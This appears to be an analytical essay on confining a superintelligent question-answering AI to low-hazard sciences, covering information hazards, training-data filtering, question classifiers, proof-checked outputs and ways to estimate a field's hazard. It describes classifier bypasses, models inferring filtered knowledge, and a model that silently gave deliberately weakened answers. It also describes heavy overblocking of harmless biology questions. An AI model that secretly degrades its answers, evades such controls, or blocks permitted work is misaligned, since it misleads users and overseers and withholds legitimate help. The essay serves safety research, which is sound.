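# Confining a superintelligent question-answering AI to low-hazard sciences, and what that would cost

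## What would a superintelligent answerer be, and why hold it to certain sciences?

An answerer is an AI system whose only action is to answer people's questions. The AI safety literature usually calls such a system an oracle. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the AI risk forum LessWrong, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If an engineer asks why a bridge design keeps failing, the answerer explains why, and people decide whether to rebuild the bridge.

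"Superintelligent" is a looser word. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, uses it in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) for AI that goes far beyond human performance at all tasks. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good similarly described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objects that this definition conflates learning with competence. Infants can do very little, yet people call them intelligent because they learn. In Drexler's usage, a system can be superintelligent at proving theorems and know no chemistry. That narrower sense is the useful one here, since a machine that serves a few sciences need not outdo people at everything.

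Under confinement by field, the answerer may answer only questions from a listed set of sciences. The listed sciences are open fields, and all others are closed. The usual candidates for opening are pure mathematics, climate modelling and parts of structural biology, which studies the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The answerer might be capable only in its open fields, or it might be able to answer questions in any field but withhold answers in the closed ones.

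### How a true answer can do harm

Much of the writing on oracles is about whether the machine itself would be safe. According to the LessWrong entry, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that any system that reliably arrives at correct beliefs must be selecting them, and so might seek more computing power to select better. Even if engineers solve this problem, and the answerer tells the truth and does as its owners wish, a risk remains because people act on what they learn.

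Bostrom (2011) named this risk in *Information Hazards*, defining an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom calls the blueprint of a nuclear weapon a data hazard, because the danger lies in the details. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without details. For example, the idea that fission could power a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared team needs, and so may a demonstration that such a bomb works. An attention hazard arises when the facts are already public but drawing attention to them causes harm. Someone who wants to do damage has many possible methods, and pointing out the most potent ones spares them a long search.

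An answerer could create all of these. The attention hazard deserves more notice than it usually gets, because a truthful ranking of published methods requires no secret facts but could still help a malicious user more than anything else they had read.

Most knowledge of this kind is dual-use, meaning that people can use it for both benefit and serious harm. Bostrom gives the example of biology, which provides ways to fight disease and malnourishment but could also provide weapons of mass destruction. An answer about how a virus enters a cell might help both a vaccine designer and someone who wants to cause disease.

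### Why rule on fields instead of answers?

A person who reviewed a superintelligent AI's answers before release would struggle to judge which were safe. The reviewer would have to understand each answer and then foresee what a capable stranger could do with it, perhaps by combining it with answers other people received earlier. But people bring such a machine questions they cannot answer themselves, so the reviewer often would not understand the response.

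Physicists did not manage this even with their own results, though they were leading experts reading work at their own level. Bostrom recalls that many of them entered the field for the joy of discovery, and that basic work in quantum and particle physics laid the theoretical foundations for the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He calls their innocence "perhaps excusable", but adds that Leo Szilard's example suggests much of it was avoidable by 1933.

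A rule about whole fields replaces case-by-case verdicts with one decision, which its makers can debate at length and settle in advance. Bostrom sketches a roughly similar policy for human research, in which society would consider which areas of knowledge to promote, which to leave alone and which to impede. He includes outsiders in the deliberation because scholars tend to believe that their own subject deserves promotion.

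Another advantage of closing a whole subject is that refusals reveal less. Bostrom notes that efforts to hide something can tip off an enemy that it is worth having. An answerer that replies to 999 questions about viruses and refuses one therefore draws attention to the one it refused. If it refuses all thousand, the asker learns only that the subject is closed, which was already clear from the published list.

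However, the history of physics also counts against the rule, because a committee listing harmless sciences in 1925 might well have included atomic physics. Judging a field takes foresight just as judging an answer does, and a mistake about a field lets through everything in it. A single hazard can also involve several fields. Bostrom notes that weapons engineers would draw on virology, medicine, genetics and biochemistry. The field rule is simpler to state and apply than a verdict on every reply, but whether it is safer depends on which fields are allowed.

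Comparing fields requires a measure of hazard and a measure of loss. The measure of hazard is dual-use density, the share of a field's possible answers that would give real help towards serious harm. In a hypothetical field where two in every thousand answers would do so, the density is 0.2 percent. The density is probably close to zero for the study of distant galaxies and much higher for the study of how viruses spread. Because the measure ignores how much harm each answer could do, a field with a tiny density could still contain a catastrophic answer.

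Value forgone is the benefit lost because the answerer does not answer questions in closed fields, and it can be measured only against a stated alternative. Suppose the answerer is open only in mathematics, and a doctor wants to ask it about a cancer drug. The loss is whatever the drug would have done for patients if the alternative is an answerer that replies to everyone on everything, but zero if the alternative is no answerer at all. Bostrom gives a reason to take such losses seriously, which is that society may still be investing too little in finding and spreading information, even after accounting for all the hazards. He also warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and whoever kept the list of open fields would hold considerable power.

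### Who has proposed limits, and for what reason?

For well over a decade, researchers have suggested restricting what people may ask a powerful AI, or what it may know, but seldom because its answers might be hazardous.

In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed a protocol for keeping a superintelligent system in a secure environment while still benefiting from it. He ranked levels of communication with the system, from unrestricted talk down to none, and settled on a middle level of "safe questions". A question is safe if a human could find the answer without the machine's help. For example, a researcher with two candidate cures for cancer might ask which to pursue first. Since the researcher could in principle have found the better one unaided, the machine speeds up the outcome without changing it.

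This limit is based on difficulty and applies to all subjects. It addresses the fear that the AI will steer events through its advice. It does little against misuse, because a weapons designer with two candidate designs could ask a question of the same form, and may lack only speed. It also rules out the answers that only a superintelligence could supply, which are the main reason for wanting one.

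*What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (Yampolskiy, 2012), a survey of ideas for handling superintelligent machines, describes limiting oracles by subject. It suggests they could range from systems that answer any question to "domain-expert-AIs" that reply only yes, no or unknown on one topic. Each such reply carries at most about 1.6 bits of information. But twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one item among a million, so short answers do not make a dangerous topic safe.

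Drexler's proposal is much more detailed. It assumes an awkward moment at which AI systems can rapidly improve themselves, nobody can see how they work inside, commercial pressure guarantees their use, and nobody has an adequate way of controlling superintelligent agents. Drexler's way through has several steps:

1. Developers set the AI to build the most compact system that can still learn and improve. This is the "distillation" of the title, and MDL stands for minimum description length, a measure of compactness. Vocabulary and facts take up room and a teacher can easily restore them, so the process tends to strip them out.
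2. They teach copies of this nearly empty learner one specialty each, from a curriculum that they have audited.
3. They restart each specialist from a fixed state for every task, so that it accumulates no knowledge from the questions it receives.
4. They link specialists together where a problem needs more than one.

The products might include superintelligent theorem provers, computer architects and designers of hypersonic aircraft. Drexler wants them to lack what a dangerous agent would need, above all broad knowledge of the world and long-range plans of its own. He concedes that the techniques cannot ensure safety by themselves, because a combination of harmless specialists could have "effectively unconstrained" abilities. His aim is also very different from limiting hazardous answers. An aircraft designer that knows only about structures, heat and airflow would be poorly equipped to take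 over the world, but its designs would still interest air forces.

Microsoft had a similar motive for its recent proposal. In November 2025 Suleyman announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", which he described as a series of "domain specific superintelligences" with limited autonomy, with medicine as the leading case. He said a more focused system "poses less severe alignment or containment challenges". Alignment here means making an AI care enough about people not to harm them, and containment means keeping it secure and under control. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that the company would put human control ahead of maximum capability.

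Suleyman cited MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system, as evidence of the value on offer. It had scored 85 percent on hard cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where he put the ceiling for human doctors at about 20 percent. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presented further results, which the journal *Science* had published. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), the system was right in 83 percent of simulated cases, compared with 36 percent for generalist doctors working alone with reference materials. The study did not compare the system with the specialists or teams who normally handle cases this hard.

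The same report shows how little MAI-DxO is confined. The system coordinates several AI agents that act like a panel of doctors, and it did best when those agents ran on OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Much of the improvement came from the stronger underlying models. The system is therefore used for medicine, but its models aren't limited to medical knowledge. Microsoft's later plans are similar. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, describes the superintelligence team as building its own frontier models and tuning them for specific industries. Suleyman's list of applications also includes an AI companion for everyone, which wouldn't be limited to a narrow field. Medicine would also be a doubtful choice for anyone mainly worried about hazardous answers, since it is among the fields that Bostrom expects bioweapons engineers to use.

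### Hubinger's "STEM AI"

The proposal closest to confinement by field is "STEM AI", described in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020). Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools, which inspect its internal workings, to check that it models nothing else. The purpose is to keep the system from modelling humans, because without a detailed model of human behaviour it would be much worse at tricking people.

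Hubinger assesses every proposal on four counts, and STEM AI does better on some than others. A proposal is outer aligned if people would like a system that perfectly pursued its training objective. STEM AI probably is not, because the best possible solver of STEM problems would be likely to develop goals, such as acquiring resources, that set it against humans. A proposal is inner aligned if training produces a system that pursues the intended objective. Keeping the model's attention on science might stop bad goals from forming, but Hubinger finds this insufficient, since a model that considers only scientific problems could still create other models that consider more. Developers would have to prevent the model from searching internally for ways to reach a goal, or ensure that any such search ignored long-run consequences. The absence of human modelling might make both easier.

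The remaining criteria concern competitiveness. Whether a leading team could train such a system without losing its lead depends on how hard scientific problems are for machine learning compared with language or robotics, a question Hubinger left open in 2020. Confinement to STEM could "massively limit the applicability" of an advanced AI, but solving problems such as protein folding or nanotechnology could bring "huge economic boons", possibly larger than those from any other form of advanced AI, along with cures for major illnesses. The resulting wealth and power might give the system's owners a decisive lead, which they could use to make other AI systems safe.

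The system could not do that safety work itself. Hubinger points out that STEM AI is the only one of the eleven proposals with this defect, and that the defect follows from its design, because the safety guarantee depends on the model never thinking about humans, and aligning an AI with humans requires thinking about them. Technology would advance without any progress in understanding alignment, and new tools could make advanced AI much easier to build but no more likely to be safe. Developers might reduce the problem by having the system do work that could help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into software, but Hubinger thinks it quite unclear how much that would help.

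This last worry also applies to confinement by field, because it concerns what people do with the answers. The rest of the case for STEM AI has a different aim, which is to avoid modelling humans, and the two aims produce different lists of permitted subjects. Nanotechnology, which involves no modelling of humans, is one of Hubinger's leading examples of a benefit, but Bostrom names advanced molecular nanotechnology as a possible source of weapons more powerful than hydrogen bombs. STEM AI must exclude literary history, which is about people, though it offers almost nothing to someone planning mass harm. Proving that a system does not model humans therefore does not show whether its answers are safe to publish.

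If an answerer is confined by field, each candidate science has to pass two tests. It must be safe, meaning that its answers would give little help towards mass harm, even after people carry them into other fields. It must also be worth having, meaning that its answers would bring large benefits compared with the alternatives. Literary history would easily pass the first test but fail the second, because answers there wouldn't help with disease, energy or the climate. Hubinger makes the same complaint about the proposal to do nothing, which is quite safe but doesn't change what would have happened anyway.

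## How could a system be held to one field?

Developers can enforce a list of open fields in training, by keeping knowledge of the closed fields out of the answerer. They can also check which field each question belongs to, or release only answers of a certain form, such as a mathematical proof that a computer has verified.

Nearly all the evidence on these limits comes from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous body of text. It stores what it learns in its parameters, the adjustable numbers in its neural network.

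### Leaving a field out of training

The most direct method is to delete a closed field's texts before training begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology relevant to weapons. They drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched the training text for documents containing at least two of the terms. Their strictest filter deleted every match, about 8 percent of the training documents. In a milder version, a small classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, checked some of the matches and restored those it classed as harmless. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter.

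The researchers tested the models with exam questions on harmless knowledge that tends to accompany the dangerous kind. The standard four-option exam was a poor measure, because always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent. In a stricter version, where the model never sees the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. They saw no loss in unrelated abilities such as common sense and reading comprehension.

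O'Brien and colleagues also tried to restore the removed knowledge by training the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens of text about the subject. The models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. But retraining is a threat only if outsiders can get the model's parameters, for example because a company publishes them. Even if the system stays on its owner's computers, a user can get help simply by supplying the missing facts. When the researchers included a passage containing the relevant fact in the question, the filtered models used it and did well, because deleting a field's facts does not delete the ability to reason about them.

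Deleting whole documents is also crude. The language model GPT-2 was trained on English documents, yet picked up basic French from stray phrases quoted in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore deleted individual words and phrases. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology, a closely related field. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents deleted instead, the equivalent fraction was only about one-thirtieth.

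Every filter depends on labels, and labels are often wrong. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* could catch 98 percent of its targets, but then only 44 percent of what it flagged was a target. Their alternative is to let the model read everything while steering the unwanted knowledge into a part of the network that they can later erase. In a model trained on English Wikipedia, they reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only those parts. For a sample of other articles, they switched those parts off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved parts to zero. This method handles missing labels better than filtering does, because once the reserved parts have begun to specialise, unlabelled biology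 text mostly changes them too.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built one model with removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Four modules allow sixteen combinations, so an owner could train once and then turn each field on or off separately. To measure what remained after removal, the researchers calculated what share of an ordinary model's training it would take to predict the field's text equally well. When half the training text had no labels, the share was 60 percent for the model with modules and 85 percent for filtered models. Much of that 60 percent probably reflects general skill with language. The researchers tested models of up to 5 billion parameters and have not confirmed that the method works at the size of leading commercial systems. They also warn that where a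 dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, clean separation may be impossible by any method.

The newest method trains the model to be worse at the closed field. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents and then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that pushed the model away from predicting medical text correctly. An attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to restore their largest model's ability to predict such text, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. But that is still only about one ten-thousandth of the roughly 20 billion tokens used in the original training.

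The table compares the results. "Loss" here measures how badly a model predicts correct answers, so a rise means that it got worse.

| Study | Largest model | Field removed | Result in that field | Cost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Biology relevant to weapons | Chance level on the stricter exam | None observed in unrelated abilities |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Near chance on two medical exams | Slight in biology, none in other sciences |
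| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | 350 retraining steps to restore it, against 50 after a standard method of erasing knowledge from a finished model | Equivalent to losing 5 to 6 percent of training compute |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp | Close to a filtered model | Small on general text |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | Loss up 4.09 (filtering alone: 1.27) | Loss up 0.59 in biology and 0.16 in general subjects (filtering alone: 0.44 and 0.03) |

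All five teams removed a small part of a broad body of knowledge. Confinement by field would instead mean keeping a few sciences and removing the rest. Removing broad subjects may be easier, since filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Models trained only on old books come closer to what confinement would need. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930. Its makers avoided using modern AI tools to read the scanned pages, because such tools can introduce present-day facts. This effort is worthwhile because telling a modern model to act as if it knew nothing after a certain date does not reliably remove the later knowledge. Nuclear fission was discovered in 1938, so a model like Talkie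 would also be well suited to testing whether a system can work out a dangerous idea it has never read about.

### Can a model infer what it never read?

Deleting a fact from training data may leave clues to it. In an early test, Treutlein and colleagues (2024, *Connecting the Dots*) further trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on distances between known cities and places with labels such as "City 50337". No document identified the places, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the place it was paired with. Afterwards the model could often identify City 50337 as Paris, and answer questions about its country and typical food, without writing out any reasoning.

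In other tasks, models worked out how biased a coin was from individual flips, and the definition of a mathematical function from pairs of inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task given to both. The ability was unreliable, though, and GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the functions at all.

The Paris result shows only a limited ability, because GPT-3.5 had already learned in its original training that Paris exists and where it is. It only had to attach a new label to that information. A model trained without any text about Paris might have placed City 50337 on a map, but it could not have named it. Filtering a whole field removes the facts as well as the labels, which makes the missing information much harder to infer.

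Later work found a similar gap between stronger and weaker models. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) trained models on descriptions of how invented chatbots behave, then tested whether the models could recognise a chatbot from its replies. GPT-4o succeeded for some behaviours and the smaller GPT-4o mini for none.

Neither experiment required a discovery, but *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a test that would. Researchers would remove a known theorem from a model, along with everything that leads to it, then supply only axioms and basic tools. The model would pass if it rebuilt the removed theorem with a proof accepted by Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically.

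*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) treats the problem statistically. A discovery is by definition absent from the training text, so the chance of making one has to come from the "missing mass", the total probability of everything not yet seen. The Good–Turing formula, which is partly the work of the same I. J. Good who described ultraintelligent machines, estimates this as

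missing mass ≈ N₁ / N,

where N is the number of observations and N₁ is the number of things observed exactly once. If a biologist catches 1,000 butterflies and 50 of them are the only specimens of their species, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 5 percent. For a language model, facts that appear only once in the training text play the part of the rare butterflies. The formula does not reveal which unseen statements are true, and the paper proves that a model's discoveries cannot be fully separated from its hallucinations, meaning its confident falsehoods.

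A fact that developers filter out of the training text is missing from it, just like a fact that nobody has discovered. Training an answerer to find undiscovered facts therefore also trains the ability that could recover the filtered ones.

### Sorting the questions

A check on questions doesn't depend on what the system knows. Since June 2026, the AI company Anthropic has run such a check on a large scale for Claude Fable 5, a model it considered too capable in biology and cybersecurity to offer to the public without strong safeguards.

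Smaller AI systems called classifiers screen every request, along with any files, web pages and stored notes that the model reads. If a classifier detects a restricted subject, the software passes the request to a weaker model and tells the user. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists the restricted subjects for versions 5 and 5.1: offensive cybersecurity, a large part of dual-use biology, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and a narrow set of tasks in building advanced AI. Biology questions go to Opus 5, and cybersecurity questions go to Opus 4.8.

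Fable's rule blocks a few subjects and leaves the rest open, which is the reverse of confining a system to one field. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains, however, that the company blocked almost all biology questions at launch, because useful and harmful work can look alike. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

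In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of biology switches by about 85 percent. Everyday questions about symptoms and lab results now usually get through. Virology, toxicology and molecular design, which overlaps with structural biology, remain blocked. Professional biologists therefore still can't use the model for their work, though Anthropic plans to offer them trusted access.

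Any classifier will sometimes block harmless questions and sometimes miss harmful ones, and making it stricter means it misses fewer harmful questions but blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin. The natural measure of this overblocking is the false-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the classifiers block, but Anthropic's documents on Fable do not include one.

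At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. That figure includes both justified and mistaken blocks. If nearly all sessions are harmless, mistaken blocks can't affect much more than 5 percent of the harmless ones. But the average includes people who never ask about biology. For a biologist with harmless questions in June, the safeguards must have triggered in close to 100 percent of sessions.

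Users can also try to disguise a forbidden question as an innocent one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that making any model fully robust against such attempts is probably impossible. Three days after Fable's launch, the US government placed the model under export controls because Amazon researchers had found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. The company considered the breach minor, since weaker models could find the same software flaws. When service resumed on July 1, a new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also flagged more harmless programming work.

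It also matters whether the system tells users when it is withholding a full answer. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable originally gave deliberately weakened answers to some questions about AI development without telling the user, and that AI researchers objected within hours. Anthropic's help page now describes a visible switch for these questions too. The objection would be even stronger for a superintelligent system, because its users often could not tell a weakened answer from a good one and so would have to doubt every reply.

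Screening also hinders outside scrutiny. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some of their test questions or sent them to the weaker model.

The hardest questions to sort belong to one field but have consequences in another. In November 2026 the astrophysicist Kevin Schawinski said he had asked Claude for a fast algorithm to factor large numbers into primes, and that the system had switched to a weaker model. The problem is pure mathematics, but a solution could break RSA, a widely used encryption method. In *Интернет готовился к квантовой угрозе*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) cautions that the reason for the switch is unknown and that the episode does not prove Claude has such an algorithm. The switch could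 have been a deliberate restriction on code-breaking mathematics or an ordinary false alarm.

### Restricting the form of the answer

Yampolskiy's yes-or-no oracles limit how much information an answer can carry. A proof checker limits what kind of thing the answer can be. In mathematics, the procedure could work like this:

1. The user writes a precise statement in a formal language such as Lean's.
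2. The answerer returns a proof in the same language.
3. Lean checks that every step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps.
4. A separate program strips out comments and invented names, where the answerer could otherwise write anything, and releases the proof only if Lean has accepted it.

The operator doesn't need to understand the proof, trust the answerer or guess at the user's motives. A laboratory recipe is not a proof, so it would not get through.

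However, Lean checks only whether a proof is valid, not what it is about. Engineers already use formal languages to prove that software and computer chips work correctly, and a determined user could restate some problems from other sciences as mathematics. Some proofs also construct the thing they prove exists. For example, a proof that a fast method exists for some task may give the method and then show that it works.

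The operator could withhold the proof and announce only that the statement is true. This would block any content hidden in the proof, but mathematicians would lose the explanation, which is often what they want most. Users could also still work out a dangerous answer from a series of verdicts, as with the yes-or-no oracles. A tighter rule would accept only statements from a fixed list, such as famous unsolved conjectures. Users could not submit their own, which would make the system much safer but also much less useful.

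Other sciences allow only weaker restrictions on output. A climate answerer could be limited to maps of temperature and rainfall, and a structural biology answerer to the positions of atoms in proteins from an approved list. Software can check that the output has the right layout, but checking whether the contents are true takes observations or experiments.

### What would hold against rediscovery?

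Limits set in training are the most vulnerable, because they depend on the answerer staying ignorant. Rathi and Radford, and Roland and colleagues, found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, but Treutlein and colleagues found that the stronger model was better at inferring what it had not been told. These results are compatible, since the filtering teams mostly measured how well small models predict text, while the inference tests were short puzzles. None of the experiments involved a system that could spend weeks on original research, which is the case that matters for a superintelligent answerer.

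How much such a system could recover would probably depend on the field. Mathematics follows from axioms, so a sufficiently capable system could in principle rebuild a deleted branch from the others. Biology is full of accidents of evolution that nobody can deduce from axioms. A system that had read only mathematics could not work out which proteins sit on the surface of a particular virus, however intelligent it was. A system for structural biology would have a much better chance, since it would know the same chemistry and many similar molecules. Ignorance is therefore a decent barrier only between distant fields. The removal experiments are consistent with this, since taking out medicine damaged biology more than it damaged any other field.

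A check on questions can still work if the system rediscovers an excluded field, because it refuses a virology question whether or not the system could work out the answer. Its weakness is that the classifier doing the checking may be less capable than the system it guards. Anthropic's classifiers are smaller than the models they guard, and a superintelligent system might see a way to make a weapon in a question that its classifier had passed as harmless.

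The answerer could help to screen questions itself, even about a field it has no knowledge of. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as an ordinary model could. After training to refuse medical questions, the best of them refused twice as often as the ordinary model, without refusing noticeably more questions on other subjects. But the filtered models were bad at telling one branch of medicine from another, such as neurology from infectious disease. A system trained this way could therefore enforce a ban on all of medicine, but not a ban on only the dangerous parts.

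The proof format is the most reliable of these limits, because the proof checker Lean applies the same rules to a proof however intelligent its source, but it is also the hardest to apply to other fields. An answerer for mathematics could combine all the limits by learning only from mathematical texts, accepting only approved formal statements and returning only checked proofs. An answerer for structural biology would have to rely on its question classifier, because its training texts would overlap with virology and no program could verify its answers.

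## How can the hazard of a whole field be measured?

Dual-use density is the share of a field's possible answers that are hazardous. It is hard to define because a field has no fixed set of answers. Mathematics alone contains infinitely many true statements, and nearly all of them interest no one. A usable definition therefore has to specify how to sample answers, and the natural way is to start from the questions people would ask.

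### A formal definition

Pick a question at random from those that users would ask in a field F, and call the answerer's reply a. Let H(a) be the harm that releasing the reply would add, averaged over everything readers might do with it. Let t be a harm threshold that the operator fixes in advance. The field's dual-use density is then

d(F) = P(H(a) ≥ t),

the probability that the reply reaches the threshold. If t is one expected death, an answer that adds a one-in-a-million chance of an attack killing a million people just passes.

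Under this definition, density depends on the users as well as the subject. Suppose one question in a hundred comes from someone looking for a way to do harm, and such questions are a thousand times as likely as ordinary ones to produce a hazardous answer. The density is then about eleven times what it would be with ordinary users alone. Density also depends on what people already know, since a reply that repeats a textbook usually adds little harm.

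Two fields with the same density can still be very different in danger, because the number of questions and the severity of the harm matter just as much. If users ask N questions, the expected number of hazardous answers is N × d. If the answers are independent of one another, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − d)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Nd).

The expected harm from those answers is N × d × s, where s is the average harm done by an answer that passes the threshold. If one answer in 1,000 in a field is hazardous and each hazardous answer causes ten deaths on average, answering 10,000 questions would cause about 100 deaths. If only one answer in 100,000 is hazardous in another field, but each causes a million deaths on average, answering the same number of questions would cause about 100,000 deaths, although the density is a hundred times lower.

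### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Value is in arbitrary units, and users ask 10,000 questions in each field.

| Field | Value | Density | Expected hazardous answers | Hazardous answers per unit of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (open) | 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Climate science (open) | 10 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Life sciences (closed) | 60 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.17 |

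Opening only mathematics and climate science keeps 15 of the 75 units of value and cuts the expected number of hazardous answers by 94 percent, from 10.6 to 0.6. The chance of at least one hazardous answer is still 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45 percent. With ten times as many questions, the expected number rises to 6 and the chance to more than 99 percent. To keep the chance below 1 percent, an operator would have to shut the system down after about 167 questions in each field.

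Confinement by field therefore delays a hazardous answer more than it prevents one, unless the densities are far lower than these or the operator also limits the number of questions. The 45 percent figure matters more if a single hazardous answer could be catastrophic, while the 94 percent reduction matters more if each one does limited damage.

The density for mathematics is a hundred times lower than for the life sciences, but mathematics is also worth much less, so it produces only about eight times fewer hazardous answers per unit of value (last column of the table). An operator willing to accept 0.6 expected hazardous answers could instead ask 600 carefully chosen questions about disease. Whether that would be better depends on how much of the value comes from the first few hundred questions.

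The 45 percent estimate also depends on hazards arising independently, which they may not. One dangerous idea could lie behind many answers, or the operator could be wrong about a whole field. Suppose the expected number of hazardous answers for the two open fields is equally likely to be 0 or 1.2. The average is still 0.6, but the chance of at least one hazardous answer falls to 35 percent. All of that risk comes from the case where the operator misjudged the fields and the expected number is 1.2, which makes the chance about 70 percent.

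Operators could try to measure real densities by collecting replies in a sealed setting and having experts grade them, but low densities make this very expensive. If graders find nothing hazardous in n answers, they can be 95 percent confident that the density is below about 3/n. Showing that mathematics stays under 1 in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 graded answers, none of them hazardous, and the graders often could not follow the work they were judging. The available evidence is much cruder, mostly records of how often governments and journals have flagged or blocked work by humans.

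### Patent secrecy orders

The broadest of these records comes from the US patent office. According to the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, the office must issue a secrecy order and withhold a patent whenever the head of an interested agency decides that publication would be "detrimental to national security". The inventor may not reveal the invention until the government lifts the order.

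Some secrecy orders, known as "John Doe" orders, apply to private inventors whose work had no government involvement. *Your patent sucks*, an interview about the system, reports 18 new ones in fiscal year 2025. Squires (2026), the patent office's director, told Congress that the office received about 475,000 new applications that year. That is about one John Doe order for every 26,000 applications.

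The rate for all secrecy orders is higher. The Federation of American Scientists counted 132 new orders in fiscal year 2017, of which 39 were John Doe orders. That is about 1 order per 3,600 applications, but only as a rough guide, because the number of applications is from 2025. Dividing the 6,543 orders in effect, the figure given in the interview, by a year's applications produces a meaningless 1.4 percent, because officials renew most orders every year and the total has built up over a long time.

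It is hard to say what these rates measure. The criteria for the orders are not public (Federation of American Scientists, 2018), and most of the affected inventions seem to have military uses. A secret radar component would count, though it might be of no use to someone planning mass harm. Most orders also cover inventions developed with government involvement (Federation of American Scientists, 2016), so the overall rate partly reflects how much military research the government pays for. Even the John Doe count, which covers private inventions, was 21 in the Federation of American Scientists (2013) figures, 39 four years later and 18 in 2025. It seems unlikely that the danger of private inventions changed that much.

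This measure is even less suited to comparing sciences, because nobody can patent a theorem or a rainfall forecast. Pure mathematics and climate modelling would therefore score close to zero however hazardous they were.

### What journals hold back

Scientific journals handle results closer to what an answerer would produce. Campbell (2005), then the editor of *Nature*, summarised several publishers' early experience in a presentation to the US government's biosecurity advisory board. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) had reviewed more than 500 manuscripts involving "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates most strictly, and had withheld none. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* had handled more than 100 involving the most dangerous class of agents, and had not blocked, delayed or changed any until a case concerning botulinum toxin.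 *Nature* had sent several papers for a dual-use assessment, but this had not affected its decisions.

Almost two decades later, ASM had still never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns, though it had published some with accompanying editorials, according to *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023). Its 16 journals use software to search each manuscript for worrying terms, and reviewers also answer questions about possible misuse. Flagged manuscripts go to the editor-in-chief and sometimes to a committee that includes current and former members of the biosecurity board.

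Finding no withheld papers in a sample of 500 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6 percent, which is six times the density invented for the life sciences above. The decision to publish is also a poor test of hazard. Editors weigh benefits against risks, so they could publish a paper that gives real help to an attacker because it would help vaccine makers more. By the time they receive a manuscript, the researchers have usually finished the experiments and may have presented them to colleagues, so withholding the paper protects less. Researchers who think a result is too dangerous to publish may also never submit it.

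Many journals have rarely checked manuscripts for dual-use risks. *One Study, Two Paths* reports a random survey of 400 life-science journals by David Resnik and colleagues at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences. Of the 155 that replied, 12 (7.7 percent) had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, and 9 (5.8 percent) had reviewed such a manuscript in the previous five years. One editor had never heard the term "dual-use" but had handled manuscripts that turned out to be dual-use. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (2014) describes screening by funders and advisory bodies, and points out that outsiders could seldom see how reviewers reached their verdicts.

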